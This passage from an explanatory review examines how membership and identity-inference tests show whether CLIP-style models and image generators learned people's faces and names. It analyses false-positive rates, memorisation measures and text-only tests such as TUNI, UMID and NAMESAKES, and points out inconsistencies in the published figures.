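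Of the 41 people with a positive result, 25 are members, so a positive result raises the probability of membership from 10% to about 61%. Of the 959 with a negative result, 75 are members, so a negative result lowers it only to about 8%.

The two rates come from different training conditions. The 24.9% belongs to a model with one pair per actor, while the 1.8% is the upper figure that Hintersdorf and colleagues give for the models with 75. The false-positive rate of the one-pair model might be higher or lower. This matters a great deal for a positive result, and hardly at all for a negative one:

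| Assumed false-positive rate | Probability of membership after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85% | 8% |
| 1.8% | 61% | 8% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |

The negative result is weak evidence because three quarters of the members in this group also test negative. A negative result is stronger evidence with 75 photographs. The next table uses a true-positive rate of 95% for that number and keeps the prior at 10% and the false-positive rate at 1.8%.

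| Captioned photographs in the training data | True-positive rate | Probability of membership after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 95% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 67% | 80% | 4% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 61% | 8% |

For an actor with 75 photographs, a negative result from a model like these is good evidence that the actor was not in the training data, but for Orrelby it is not. If a company runs the attack on her, gets a negative result and tells her that it did not use her pictures, she has learned almost nothing about whether that is true. The attack is least able to show that a company did not use people's pictures when those people have the fewest other ways to find out.

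For some purposes, though, Orrelby cares more about the link than about membership. If she worries that a stranger could use the model to name her, a negative result is mildly reassuring whatever the training data contained, because the model failed to pick her name from a list. A stranger might still succeed with another photograph, different wording or a better method.

### Comparing models instead of people

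The experiment with planted identities compares 100 actors whose pictures were in the training data with 100 whose pictures were not. Hintersdorf and colleagues do not mention assigning the actors to the groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as how distinctive their faces are. Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies here, that proving a model was trained on someone's data requires comparing models trained with and without that person's data.

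The researchers could have largely separated the effect of the planted pictures from other causes by training a second set of models with the two groups exchanged, so that each actor was a member for one model and a non-member for the other. If both models pick an actor's name, they do so for some reason other than the planted pictures.

*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses a comparison of this kind, but tests for objects in pictures rather than names. Its method extends an earlier test for image-only models in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023). The problem is to distinguish what a model has memorized about one picture from what it could infer from general patterns. Any competent model will predict boats from a caption that mentions a regatta, but if it also predicts the red thermos flask on the jetty, it may have memorized the photograph.

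The researchers split their data at random into two non-overlapping sets, A and B, and train a CLIP model on each. They take a caption from set A and use each model to find the images closest to it in a third, public collection. Software lists the objects in those images, and the researchers compare the list with the objects in the original photograph. For example, the photograph might contain a boat, a trophy, a thermos flask and a dog. If model A's images contain the first three and model B's contain only the boat and the trophy, model A has recovered 75% of the objects and model B 50%. Model B shows how much a model can recover without training on the photograph, so the difference of 25 percentage points estimates how much model A memorised.

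One gap proves little, since either model can be ahead by luck. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore calculate, over the whole of set A,

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\#\{\text{A recovers more}\}-\#\{\text{B recovers more}\}}{\#\{\text{all pairs in set A}\}}$$

which should be about zero if nothing is memorised. For models trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.2%. The gap shrank as the training sets grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but it did not disappear. Memorisation was also uneven, with a small number of pairs showing much larger differences than the rest.

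Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that the models in the planted experiment did not overfit during their fifty training passes, because accuracy on held-out data kept rising throughout. But Jayaraman and colleagues found that longer training both improved accuracy on ImageNet and increased memorisation, so rising accuracy does not show that a model has stopped memorising individual pairs. Stopping after 20 passes instead of 200 reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it.

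The study can't provide a rate for faces because Jayaraman and colleagues blurred the faces in their LAION experiments and counted objects. Even with the faces visible, software that lists objects such as boats and thermos flasks would miss a link between a face and a name. But the same design would work for identities. A researcher could train two models, plant Orrelby's pictures in the training data of one, and compare how often each model picks her name.

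Wang and colleagues avoid the object software by comparing CLIP scores directly. For an image *I* and its caption *T*, they take a model *f* that trained on the pair and a model *g* that did not, and calculate

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T)$$

Here *A* is the pair's score minus both the image's average score with unrelated captions and the caption's average score with unrelated images. Both models give an easy pair a high *A*, so the difference is small. The researchers test thousands of pairs with the same two models because training a new model for every pair would cost too much.

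Wang and colleagues found the strongest memorisation in pairs with wrong or imprecise captions. When they gave 500 images the wrong captions, those pairs averaged 0.586 on this measure, compared with 0.440 for 4,500 correctly captioned ones. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder. The researchers did not test names, but if a club secretary posts a photograph of the runner-up with Orrelby's caption, a model might memorise that pair more strongly than a correct one. Even then, it might not give Orrelby's name to a new picture of the runner-up, because that requires recognising the face, not just remembering one picture.

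All these comparisons need a second model, which an outsider usually cannot train. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) avoid training one. For image-text models, they use an existing text model to find similar captions in a public dataset, and treat the objects in the images paired with those captions as what anyone could have guessed from the original caption. Outsiders can therefore test models that have already been released. Averaged over many pictures, this test gave results close to those of the two-model test, and the released models memorised less than similar models trained on a smaller part of the data.

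Average results are not enough to judge one person's case. In the image-only experiments, where the task was to guess an object from its background, the substitutes for the second model agreed on only about 40% of individual pictures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that such a substitute can therefore overestimate memorisation. Orrelby could use a test like this to learn whether a released model tends to memorise its training data, but the result would be a poor basis for a claim about her own photograph.

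## Audits of publicly released models

Experiments with planted identities use small models that nobody deploys. To learn what a widely used model has stored about people, researchers have to test the released model itself. This gives them realistic names and captions, and training data on the scale of real products, but they have to work out who is in that data because they no longer choose it.

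### OpenAI's test on celebrities

In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this kind on the company's own model, CLIP. They gave it about 8,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and had it choose each person's name from lists of 100, 1,000 or 2,000 celebrities.

| CLIP model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
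| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Guessing | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

These scores are strong evidence of face-name links. Even if only 50 of the 1,000 names fitted a face's sex, age and ethnicity, a guess among them would be right 2% of the time instead of 43%. The wrong names also belonged to celebrities, so a tendency to pick familiar names for portraits would not have helped, although it might have in the experiment with planted identities. Expanding the list from 1,000 to 2,000 names lowered the best model's score by only 1.1 percentage points, probably because extra names make little difference where a link is strong.

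OpenAI's researchers were interested in surveillance and did not set out to test identity inference. They scored single photographs and had no group of people known to be absent from the training data, so the results give no false-positive rate. They thought CLIP had little appeal for surveillance, since commercial products such as Google's Celebrity Recognition did better, but found it noteworthy that CLIP had learned the names from its general training data, without any dataset made for the task. They called the results "(relatively) strong". A few months later, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) reported the same figures in *Evaluating CLIP* and called them "(surprisingly) strong".

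The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rubab and colleagues have since measured 88.7% accuracy for a CLIP model choosing among 500 celebrities, although they used different people and photographs. Both OpenAI papers also warn that CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned faces, and neither paper's results could be broken down by race, sex or age.

### The LAION-400M audit

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't look up who is in it. The OpenCLIP project trained models of the same design on LAION-400M, whose captions anyone can search. Hintersdorf and colleagues audited three of these models and used the captions to decide which people counted as members of the training set.

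The researchers began with the 507 actors in FaceScrub for whom they had at least thirty photographs, and found all of them in the captions. To get some non-members, they picked nine male and nine female European actors whom they did not expect to find in English-language films or series, but ten of these 18 were also in the captions. They then dropped everyone with 300 or more mentions so that the most famous people would not distort the results. This left 152 people, with 144 members and 8 non-members.

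With thirty photographs per person, the attack found these shares of the members:

| Model | Members found | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 69.1% | 62.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.6% | 72.8% |

The share of members the attack found again rose roughly with the logarithm of their number of mentions. On ViT-L/14, the attack found about three in five of those with 25 to 50 mentions. That figure is imprecise because the researchers split the members into twelve groups by number of mentions, with about a dozen people in each. If the attack finds seven people out of twelve, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 85%.

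Even so, the result suggests that detection depends more on the number of someone's pictures in the training data than on their share of it, a question the planted experiment left open. In that experiment, one picture among 2.8 million was enough to detect 24.9% of the members. Here, 25 to 50 mentions among 400 million is a share only a sixth to a third as large. If the share were what mattered, the attack should have found fewer than a quarter of these people, but it found far more.

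The models trained on LAION-400M are much more accurate in general, which could explain part of the difference. But ViT-B/32, which the researchers also trained on planted identities, showed a similar pattern when trained on LAION-400M. The attack also needed fewer test photographs against the LAION-400M version than against the planted one. This suggests that a larger training set does not hide the few pictures of someone like Orrelby as thoroughly as one might hope.

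However, the people with few mentions were not obscure. Some were European television actors and comedians who were famous at home but rare in a dataset drawn mostly from English-language websites. Thirty mentions of such a person may come with thirty sharp portraits from award ceremonies, while the images for a local politician with as many mentions may include group photographs, council buildings and a parish newsletter's logo.

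### Zero errors among eight people

None of the eight non-members tested positive on any of the three models, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 31%. To derive that figure, suppose that the attack wrongly flags a share *f* of all non-members. The chance that eight of them, picked at random, all test negative is (1 − *f*)<sup>8</sup>. The largest *f* that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

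$$(1-f)^8=0.05,\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate. The result tables in Hintersdorf and colleagues' published version list 145 members and seven non-members, and with seven non-members the bound is 35%. Running the attack on three models does not lower the bound, because the researchers tested the same few people each time. To bring it down to 1%, they would have needed to test 299 non-members without an error.

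The false-positive rate affects how likely it is that a person who tests positive was in the training data. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of being in the data and the attack identifies 69% of members. At a false-positive rate of 2.1%, the theoretical limit for 21 templates and 1,000 exchangeable names, a positive result raises that chance to about 79%. At a false-positive rate of 31%, it raises the chance only to about 20%. The theoretical limit is probably closer to the true rate, but it assumes that the list of names suits the person, and a measurement should check that assumption.

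### Seven thousand members and a thousand non-members

Webster and Furon repeated the audit on a much larger scale. They drew their subjects from VGGFace2, a dataset of about 8,000 people with hundreds of photographs of each. Roughly a quarter of the people are not white, and about half are women. They searched for each name in the two billion captions of LAION-2B, ignoring accents and capitalization, and treated people with more than ten mentions as members. This gave about 7,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

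With so many non-members, the researchers could fix a false-positive rate first and then count how many members the test found at that rate. They also tried a single template with all of the roughly one million names they had collected from Wikipedia, in addition to the original design (20 templates and 1,000 names) and the one with a single template and 20,000 names. For the million-name design, they used only ten photographs per person to limit the number of queries.

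| Model | 1,000 names, at 1% | 20,000 names, at 1% | A million names, at 1% | 1,000 names, at 0.25% | 20,000 names, at 0.25% | A million names, at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | 55.4% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 16.7% | 22.9% | 34.6% |
| ViT-B-32 | 54.5% | 57.2% | 52.8% | 13.5% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 54.0% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 57.9% | 19.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

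In Webster and Furon's larger audit, the original design finds 45 to 55% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 69 to 81% in the LAION-400M audit. The drop is more striking because the larger audit did not exclude the most famous people, who should be the easiest to find. But the two audits measured different things, since Hintersdorf and colleagues called a person a member after one winning template and then counted the errors, while Webster and Furon fixed the error rate in advance. Webster and Furon also tested a more varied group of people. The larger and more varied lists of names helped most at the strict setting, which fits their suspicion that the American list causes false positives in such a group.

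A stricter test finds fewer members but makes each positive result more convincing. If a person has a 10% prior chance of membership, a positive result from ViT-G-14, using the original design at a 1% false-positive rate, raises that chance to 86%. A positive result from ViT-H-14, using a million names at a 0.25% false-positive rate, raises it to 94%. The stricter rate is less certain because it amounts to only two or three false positives among 1,000 non-members, compared with ten at the 1% rate. A few unusual faces or wrong labels could therefore change the figures considerably.

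### Choosing from a million names

Webster and Furon also tried identity extraction, mainly by having the model select from about a million names, drawn from VGGFace2 and the titles of Wikipedia articles about living people. The attack counts how often each name ranks first across a person's photographs, then returns either the name most often ranked first or no name.

A simple rule would accept the leading name if it wins often enough. Webster and Furon noticed that when the attack was wrong, several names tended to have similar counts, whereas a correct name usually stood alone. Their improved rule therefore compares the top two. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the frequency of the leading name and *f*<sub>2</sub> that of the runner-up, the attack gives the name only when

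$$\frac{f_1}{f_2}>\tau$$

For example, suppose one name wins 60% of the time and the next wins 3%. The ratio is 20, and the attack gives the top name. If the top two names win 25% and 22% of the time, the ratio is about 1.1, and the attack gives no name, although a simple 20% threshold would have accepted the top one.

Webster and Furon report how many people the attack names correctly at a given precision, which is the share of the names it gives that are right. These are the results of the improved rule for models trained on LAION-2B:

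| Model | All photographs, 99.5% precision | All photographs, 95% precision | Ten photographs, 99.5% precision | Ten photographs, 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | 32.5% | 47.4% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | 23.2% | 41.9% | 3.0% | 34.2% |
| EVA-E-14 | 21.8% | 44.3% | 0.03% | 41.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 15.9% | 41.8% | 1.4% | 34.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.7% | 38.6% | 0.6% | 30.0% |

In the best case, the attack named about a third of the people and was wrong once in 200 answers. In the supplement to Webster and Furon's paper, one model gave almost 2,000 names before its first mistake. Neither random guessing among a million names nor general associations between faces and names could produce this result. It is probably the clearest evidence that released CLIP models contain face-name links for thousands of people.

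Comparing the top two names works well only with many photographs, because ten are too few to estimate how often a runner-up wins. For most models, ten photographs were enough to identify hardly anyone at 99.5% precision, but still 30% to 42% of people at 95%.

The precision also depends on who is in the photographs. About seven in eight of the people in VGGFace2 counted as members, and all their names were on the list. At 99.5% precision, the best model's roughly 3,000 answers include about 15 wrong names. In the worst case, all 15 would be given to the 1,000 non-members, an error rate of 1.5% for that group. At that rate, in a crowd of 10,000 people of whom only 100 are as well documented as the members, the attack would name about 43 of those 100 correctly and give wrong names to about 149 of the others. Nearly four in five of its answers would be wrong. Orrelby has no Wikipedia article,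 so with this list the attack could never name her correctly, but it could mistake her for someone else.

Webster and Furon also tried to do without a ready-made list. They adjusted a language model so that its captions scored higher and higher with a person's photographs, collected the names in those captions, and checked them with the selection attack. The early captions were often nonsense. Later ones usually settled on the right profession, such as politics or sport, even when the name was wrong. The true name turned up for 11 to 13% of the people when the target was a model trained on LAION-2B, and about 7% survived the check at 95% precision. The method relies partly on what the language model has learned about a person, which again favours the famous. (The researchers obtained candidate names from chat assistants as well, and extracted some names from CLIP models whose developers had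 blurred faces before training.)

The researchers also tested how much of the success comes from faces. VGGFace2 pictures include a little of the area around the head. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly to the face, the share of names extracted from ViT-G-14 at 95% precision fell from 44.8% to 25.9%. When they heavily blurred only the face, it fell to 0.03%. The face is therefore necessary, but hair, clothing or background contribute a good deal. Cropping also removes useful detail about the head itself, so irrelevant clues may not account for the whole drop.

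### Names in captions as labels

Both audits count people as members based on names in the captions, though the pictures may show someone else. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that people can share a name but assume that celebrities' names are distinctive enough. Counting people who are not in the pictures as members makes the attack look weaker than it is. If a tenth of the supposed members have no picture in the data, even a perfect test would find only 90% of them.

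Counting members as non-members can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Webster and Furon count people with more than ten mentions as members, but they do not explain in the paper or its supplement how they classified people with one to ten. The two groups add up to roughly the whole collection, so these people probably count as non-members. If 200 of the 1,000 non-members had a few captioned pictures and the attack detected a quarter of them, its measured false-positive rate would be at least 5%, even if it never flagged anyone who was truly absent. Lowering that rate to 1% would require a stricter threshold, which would make the attack miss members it could otherwise have found. People who appear only under a nickname or with their names in another alphabet cause the same problem.

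Searching captions to determine membership may make the attack look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the non-members most at risk of being misidentified as members. A very common name will appear many times in two billion captions because other people share it, so the search will label someone with that name a member even if no picture of them was ever online. The measured false-positive rate therefore comes from people whose names are rare in the captions. A model may seldom predict such names for any face, but it could be more likely to predict a common name that was paired with many similar faces in training. Neither audit can show how often this happens to people who are absent from the training data.

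*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* rejects audits of public models for similar reasons and uses planted identities instead. The objection is strongest for an audit of OpenAI's own CLIP, because nobody outside the company can search its training data. Researchers can search LAION's captions and could improve the labels by comparing a sample of the matching pictures with known photographs of each person. Neither team reports making this comparison for its LAION audit.

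Planted data have the opposite weakness, since the labels are clean but the captions are unrealistic and the models are weak. Such experiments are better for measuring how detection changes with the number of pictures. They can't show whether a model trained on billions of messy captions learns names at all. Extracting names from a million candidates does show this, and it doesn't require a list of non-members. If CLIP gives the right name for thousands of faces, it must have learned those names somewhere. The weak labels in audits of released models affect this result much less than they affect the false-positive rates, which a person bringing a complaint would need.

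### Model size

In the LAION-400M audit, the share of members (people whose photos were in the training data) that the attack found rose from 69.1% on the weakest model, ViT-B/32, to 80.6% on the strongest, ViT-L/14. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that the attack finds more members on larger models, but most of the rise has little to do with size. ViT-B/16 has almost the same number of parameters, or weights, as ViT-B/32, but it divides a picture into squares 16 pixels wide instead of 32. This difference accounts for 7.6 of the 11.5 percentage points. The step to ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has more than three times as many parameters, adds 3.9 points, or about six people out of 145.

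OpenAI's celebrity test shows a similarly modest effect of model scale. RN50x64 uses about sixteen times as much computation as RN50x4 but was only 3.6 points better with 100 names and 1.4 points better with 1,000. RN50x16, the model in between, did slightly worse than RN50x4.

Webster and Furon see no clear relationship between model size and the share of names that can be extracted. At 99.5% precision, the attack extracted 23.2% of the names from the small ViT-B-32 but only 0.7% from the much larger ViT-H-14. It extracted the most from ViT-G-14, another large model. But a few confident mistakes, perhaps caused by mislabelled photographs, could ruin a model's score on this measure, because every wrong name must be offset by 199 right ones. At 95% precision, the extraction rates for the five models range from 38.6% to 47.4%, with ViT-B-32 in the middle. In the inference test with a million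 names and a false-positive rate of 1%, ViT-B-32 scored lowest, five to eight points behind the larger models. Larger models may therefore be slightly more vulnerable, but the effect is small enough for the choice of measure to hide or reverse it.

Radford and colleagues guessed that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to learn their name. They cited the celebrity results as support, but those results compare models without separating people by how often they appear in the training data. The LAION-400M audit does separate them, and Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the pattern as very similar for all three models, which gives the guess little support. However, each group had about a dozen people, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement among those with few mentions.

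## Tests that start from a name alone

All the tests described so far need photographs of the person, which an auditor may not have or may not want to submit. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2025) presents a test for CLIP models that needs only the name. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026), by Cheng and other researchers, refines it into a test called UMID. With an image generator, the tester can instead enter a name and examine the faces it produces.

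### Why an auditor may want no photograph

Sending a model a new photograph can itself harm privacy, which the UMID paper calls the "auditor's dilemma". The paper considers a government agency examining an openly released model, and an outside firm that receives a company's model but is not allowed to see its user database. It asserts, without a legal analysis, that privacy law keeps both from handling people's photographs.

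How much a photograph exposes depends on who runs the model. If Tamsin Orrelby uploads a snapshot to a company's website, the company may keep it. If she runs an openly released model on her own computer, the snapshot stays there, and a finished model does not learn from the pictures it processes. TUNI and UMID need access to the model's weights, so they work mainly in the second case, where exposure matters least. A better argument for them is that photographs are hard to obtain. To screen ten thousand names with the original attack, a regulator would first have to assemble a large collection of labelled faces, which would be a privacy problem of its own.

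### Working backwards from a name

Both tests search for images that fit the name:

1. Turn the name into an embedding with the text encoder.
2. Start from an image of random noise and change its pixels in 1,000 small steps, each meant to raise the image's CLIP score with the name.
3. Keep the embedding of the finished image, and repeat step 2 from fresh noise until there are 100 such embeddings.
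4. Measure how close they are to the name's embedding (similarity) and how widely they spread (variability).
5. Do the same for strings of gibberish such as "D2;l-NOXRT", and train four anomaly detectors on the results. These are programs that learn what ordinary cases look like and flag the exceptions. If three of them flag the name, declare the person a member.

The researchers expect a name from the training data to pull the image towards the same place in every run. An unfamiliar name should give weaker guidance, so the runs end further from the name and from each other.

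Let *v<sub>t</sub>* be the name's embedding, *v*<sup>(1)</sup> to *v*<sup>(*n*)</sup> the embeddings of the finished images, and *v̄* their average. In UMID the two measures are

$$S=v_t\cdot\bar v$$

$$D^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v^{(i)}-\bar v\rVert^2$$

TUNI averages the separate CLIP scores and takes the square root of *D*², which comes to much the same thing.

For example, suppose the name's embedding is (1, 0). If two runs both end at (0.8, 0.6), *S* is 0.8 and *D*² is 0. If one ends at (0.8, 0.6) and the other at (0.8, −0.6), *S* is still 0.8 but *D*² is 0.36.

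The measures overlap, though, because *D*² can't exceed 1 − *S*² when all embeddings have length 1. If *S* is 0.8, *D*² can be at most 0.36, and if *S* is 0.95, *D*² must be less than 0.1.

The UMID researchers also prove a theorem that these measures separate members from non-members if there are enough runs. But they assume that a member's runs nearly all end in one place and that a non-member's runs spread evenly over many places, which is close to assuming the result. To check part of this, they compared non-members' embeddings with random vectors and found cosine similarities centred on zero. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any fixed vector is nearly at right angles to a random one, so members' embeddings should give the same result, and support for the method has to come from its experiments.

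Step 2 also limits who can run the test, because the tester needs the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Computing it normally requires the model's weights. Li and colleagues describe a tester who can only query the model, yet their procedure uses gradient descent. The UMID researchers state explicitly that the tester needs gradients. Someone without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value in turn and recording the score, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so 100 runs of 1,000 steps would take about 15 billion queries. More efficient methods would need fewer. The original attack needs only 630,000 scores and no gradients, so it can test some models behind a company's interface that UMID can't.

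### Accuracy on planted identities

Li and colleagues tested TUNI on the CLIP models that Hintersdorf and colleagues had trained with planted identities. The next table shows the text-only results for models trained on one photograph of each planted actor. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and the equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Model | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Chance of membership after a positive, if 10% before |
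|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 15.5% | 41% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 93.6% | 97.5% | 15.7% | 41% |
| ViT-B/32 | 68.4% | 63.9% | 26.2% | 21% |

The test is 92% accurate, but it wrongly flags about one non-member in six or seven. The attack with photographs finds far fewer members when each has one training picture, but it also flags far fewer non-members, so a positive result from it is stronger evidence of membership.

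The weak result on ViT-B/32 matters most because most of the released models that researchers have audited are also vision transformers. The UMID researchers attribute the weakness to better generalisation in such models, but they tested only one vision transformer design.

The paper reports a better result for a test group in which only 10% of the people were members. UMID found 90% of those members at a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so a positive result would raise the probability that someone was a member from 10% to 76%. The paper does not name the model tested, and if the group came from the same 200 actors, it included only about eleven members.

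UMID's text-only results for CLIP can't count as a second measurement. All 18 published figures match TUNI's to within 0.0001, although the two papers describe different settings. TUNI used 50 gibberish strings and existing models, while UMID used 100 strings and models that the researchers say they trained from scratch. UMID adds a test of CLAP, a model that matches sound recordings with text, where accuracy ranged from 82% to 93%.

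UMID's reported speed of about 0.6 seconds per name is also doubtful. Completing a hundred runs of 1,000 steps in that time would require more than 160,000 steps a second on four graphics cards. The figure probably leaves out most of the optimisation.

### The comparison with the photograph attack

Both papers conclude that the text-only test beats the identity inference attack, but their figures for the attack are inconsistent. For ResNet-50 with one training photograph per actor, they report a precision of 0.69, a true-positive rate of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.68. With 100 members and 100 non-members, a true-positive rate of 0.40 means the attack identified 40 members. A precision of 0.69 then implies about 18 false positives, which leaves 82 non-members correctly classified. The accuracy would therefore be (40 + 82)/200, or 0.61. The published figures would be consistent only if about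 41% of the people were members instead of half.

The 18% false-positive rate is also about ten times the rate that Hintersdorf and colleagues measured. In one place, Li and colleagues describe the attack as using 1,000 prompt templates instead of 21. If they ran it with that many, the model had far more chances to match each person to the right name by luck.

The two later papers also show no effect from the number of training photographs. On ResNet-50, their attack finds 40.3% of the members when each has one training photograph and 40.0% when each has 75. In the original study, the rate rose from about a quarter to over 95%. The attack used three test photographs in the later papers instead of thirty, which would weaken it somewhat. But Hintersdorf and colleagues found that extra test photographs made little difference on ViT-B/32 once an actor had more than ten training pairs, and the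 later papers report only 38% on that model with 75. The version of the attack tested in the later papers was probably faulty or heavily altered, so their comparison does not show that a name works better than a photograph.

### Gibberish and unseen names

The anomaly detectors are trained on gibberish, so they test whether a model responds to a name differently from gibberish. In the planted data this is close to a test of membership, because the other captions had generic words in place of names. Ordinary web captions, however, contain many Tamsins and many surnames that resemble Orrelby. Hester Quillory is an invented name that appears in no training data, but with a model trained on such captions it might still steer every run towards a portrait of a woman. The detectors would then flag the name because it resembles real ones.

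The false positives in the table may be an early sign of this problem, since the non-members have real names that the models had not learned to match with faces. Neither paper measures how much worse the problem becomes in a model trained on billions of captions.

The closest thing to a test of the problem uses gibberish that looks more like names. The UMID researchers worried that a company might detect meaningless queries and return misleading answers, so they used a language model to help compose strings such as "Karinix", "Vexilith" and "Zylogene". With these strings as the reference, accuracy on the planted actors fell only from 95.4% to 94.1% with one training photograph per actor, and from 95.6% to 93.9% with 75.

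However, those figures come from a version of UMID that also uses a photograph, which the auditor keeps private and compares with the images from step 2 using separate face recognition software. This comparison could hide damage to the text-only part. The strings also resemble drug names more than people's names. A more convincing reference would be several hundred invented full names that match the person's name in sex, language and generation, like the distractor names in a careful identity inference attack.

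Even with a better reference, the test could not distinguish between people who share a name, because it doesn't use a picture of the person's face. The UMID researchers count a name as a member if any training pair contains it. If a singer were also called Tamsin Orrelby, the rower could test positive because of the singer's pictures.

### Altered names as controls

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares real names with made-up names instead of gibberish. Its test is for image generators and requires neither the model's weights nor a photograph of the person. The dataset covers 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages and measures their fame by page views on 1 January 2026. The least famous had about ten views.

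For each person, the researchers made an altered name by replacing every part with a similarly spelled name that starts with the same letter. Tamsin Orrelby might become "Tamsyn Orrelly". No altered name matched any of the roughly 190,000 people in the Wikipedia pool. They then had four generators, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and two of Flux, produce four pictures for every name.

Face recognition software measured how closely the generated faces resembled the person's Wikipedia photograph. Likeness increased with the logarithm of fame, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the generator. Squared, these correlations mean that fame accounts for 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness. Page views on a single day are a crude measure of fame, and fame is only a rough guide to how many captioned pictures of the person a generator trained on.

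The test uses only the generated faces. It measures how much the four faces for a name differ, using the same formula as UMID's *D*², and how closely their average resembles the average for the most similar other name. If the generator has learned a person's face, that face should recur. For an unknown name, the generator tends to produce four different faces, whose average resembles the averages for other unknown names.

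Alper and colleagues use AUC to report how well these measures separate real names from altered ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Generator | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
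| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the tenth of people with the fewest page views, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Even these people are notable enough to have a Wikipedia page with a photograph, so the test would probably work no better on someone like Orrelby.

Alper and colleagues treat the near-chance result as evidence that altered names are good stand-ins for people a generator has not learned. They also suggest that the test correctly finds nothing for obscure people. But the result would look the same if the generators held faint links that the test is too weak to detect. With about 127 people in the group, random variation could move an AUC of 0.5 up or down by about 0.07, which is enough to hide a small effect.

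A familiar name does not always produce the right face. For one celebrity, the SDXL models generated recognisable faces while the Flux models generated unrelated ones, even though the test also separates most famous names from altered ones on Flux. The measures explain only about a third of the variation in likeness on the Flux models, compared with 58% on SDXL-Base. A consistent face is therefore weak evidence of memorisation by itself, but it is a reason to compare the face with a real photograph if someone can do that lawfully.

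The face recognition software adds its own errors. Its likeness scores correlated much more strongly with human ratings for white people (0.74) than for Asian people (0.36), and nearly three-quarters of the people in the dataset are white. Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone to decide a single person's case.

### How many pictures a generator needs

Fame is only a stand-in for the number of training pictures. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted the pictures directly in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* to find the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training pictures from which a generator can produce a recognisable person or painting style.

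The ideal experiment would train a separate generator for each number of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a subject with 100,000 available pictures, even with a search strategy that kept the number of models small. They instead compared different people within existing models, using 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They made the same comparison for 800 painting styles.

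For each person, they searched the training captions for the name and used face recognition to discard pictures of anyone else. They then generated 1,000 new pictures of the person and measured the likeness. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find where likeness changed most clearly. Across the models and both kinds of subject, this point fell between 200 and 600 pictures.

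The method assumes that people differ only in how many pictures they have, so the result for someone with 500 pictures is what someone with 50 would get with 450 more. Verma and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it held. They also assume that every picture contributes equally, which is doubtful if one person has 500 varied portraits and another has 500 copies of the same snapshot. This kind of algorithm may also place a break in a curve that rises gradually. The threshold is best read as a typical value for a group, and some people below it may still be recognisable.

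In that count, on average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a subject showed it. If the same share applied to the LAION-400M audit, people with 25 to 50 mentions would appear in only about 15 to 30 training pictures.

Verma and colleagues suggest that claims of privacy violation are less likely to be true when a person has fewer pictures than the threshold. That is reasonable if the claim is that a generator can reproduce the person's face, but it doesn't follow if the claim is that a company trained on their pictures or that a model can name them from a photo.

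### Recognising a face and drawing one

Orrelby has three captioned pictures online, far below the imitation threshold, so a generator given her name would probably produce an image of someone else. CLIP might still match her name to a real photograph of her, because recognition is easier than generation.

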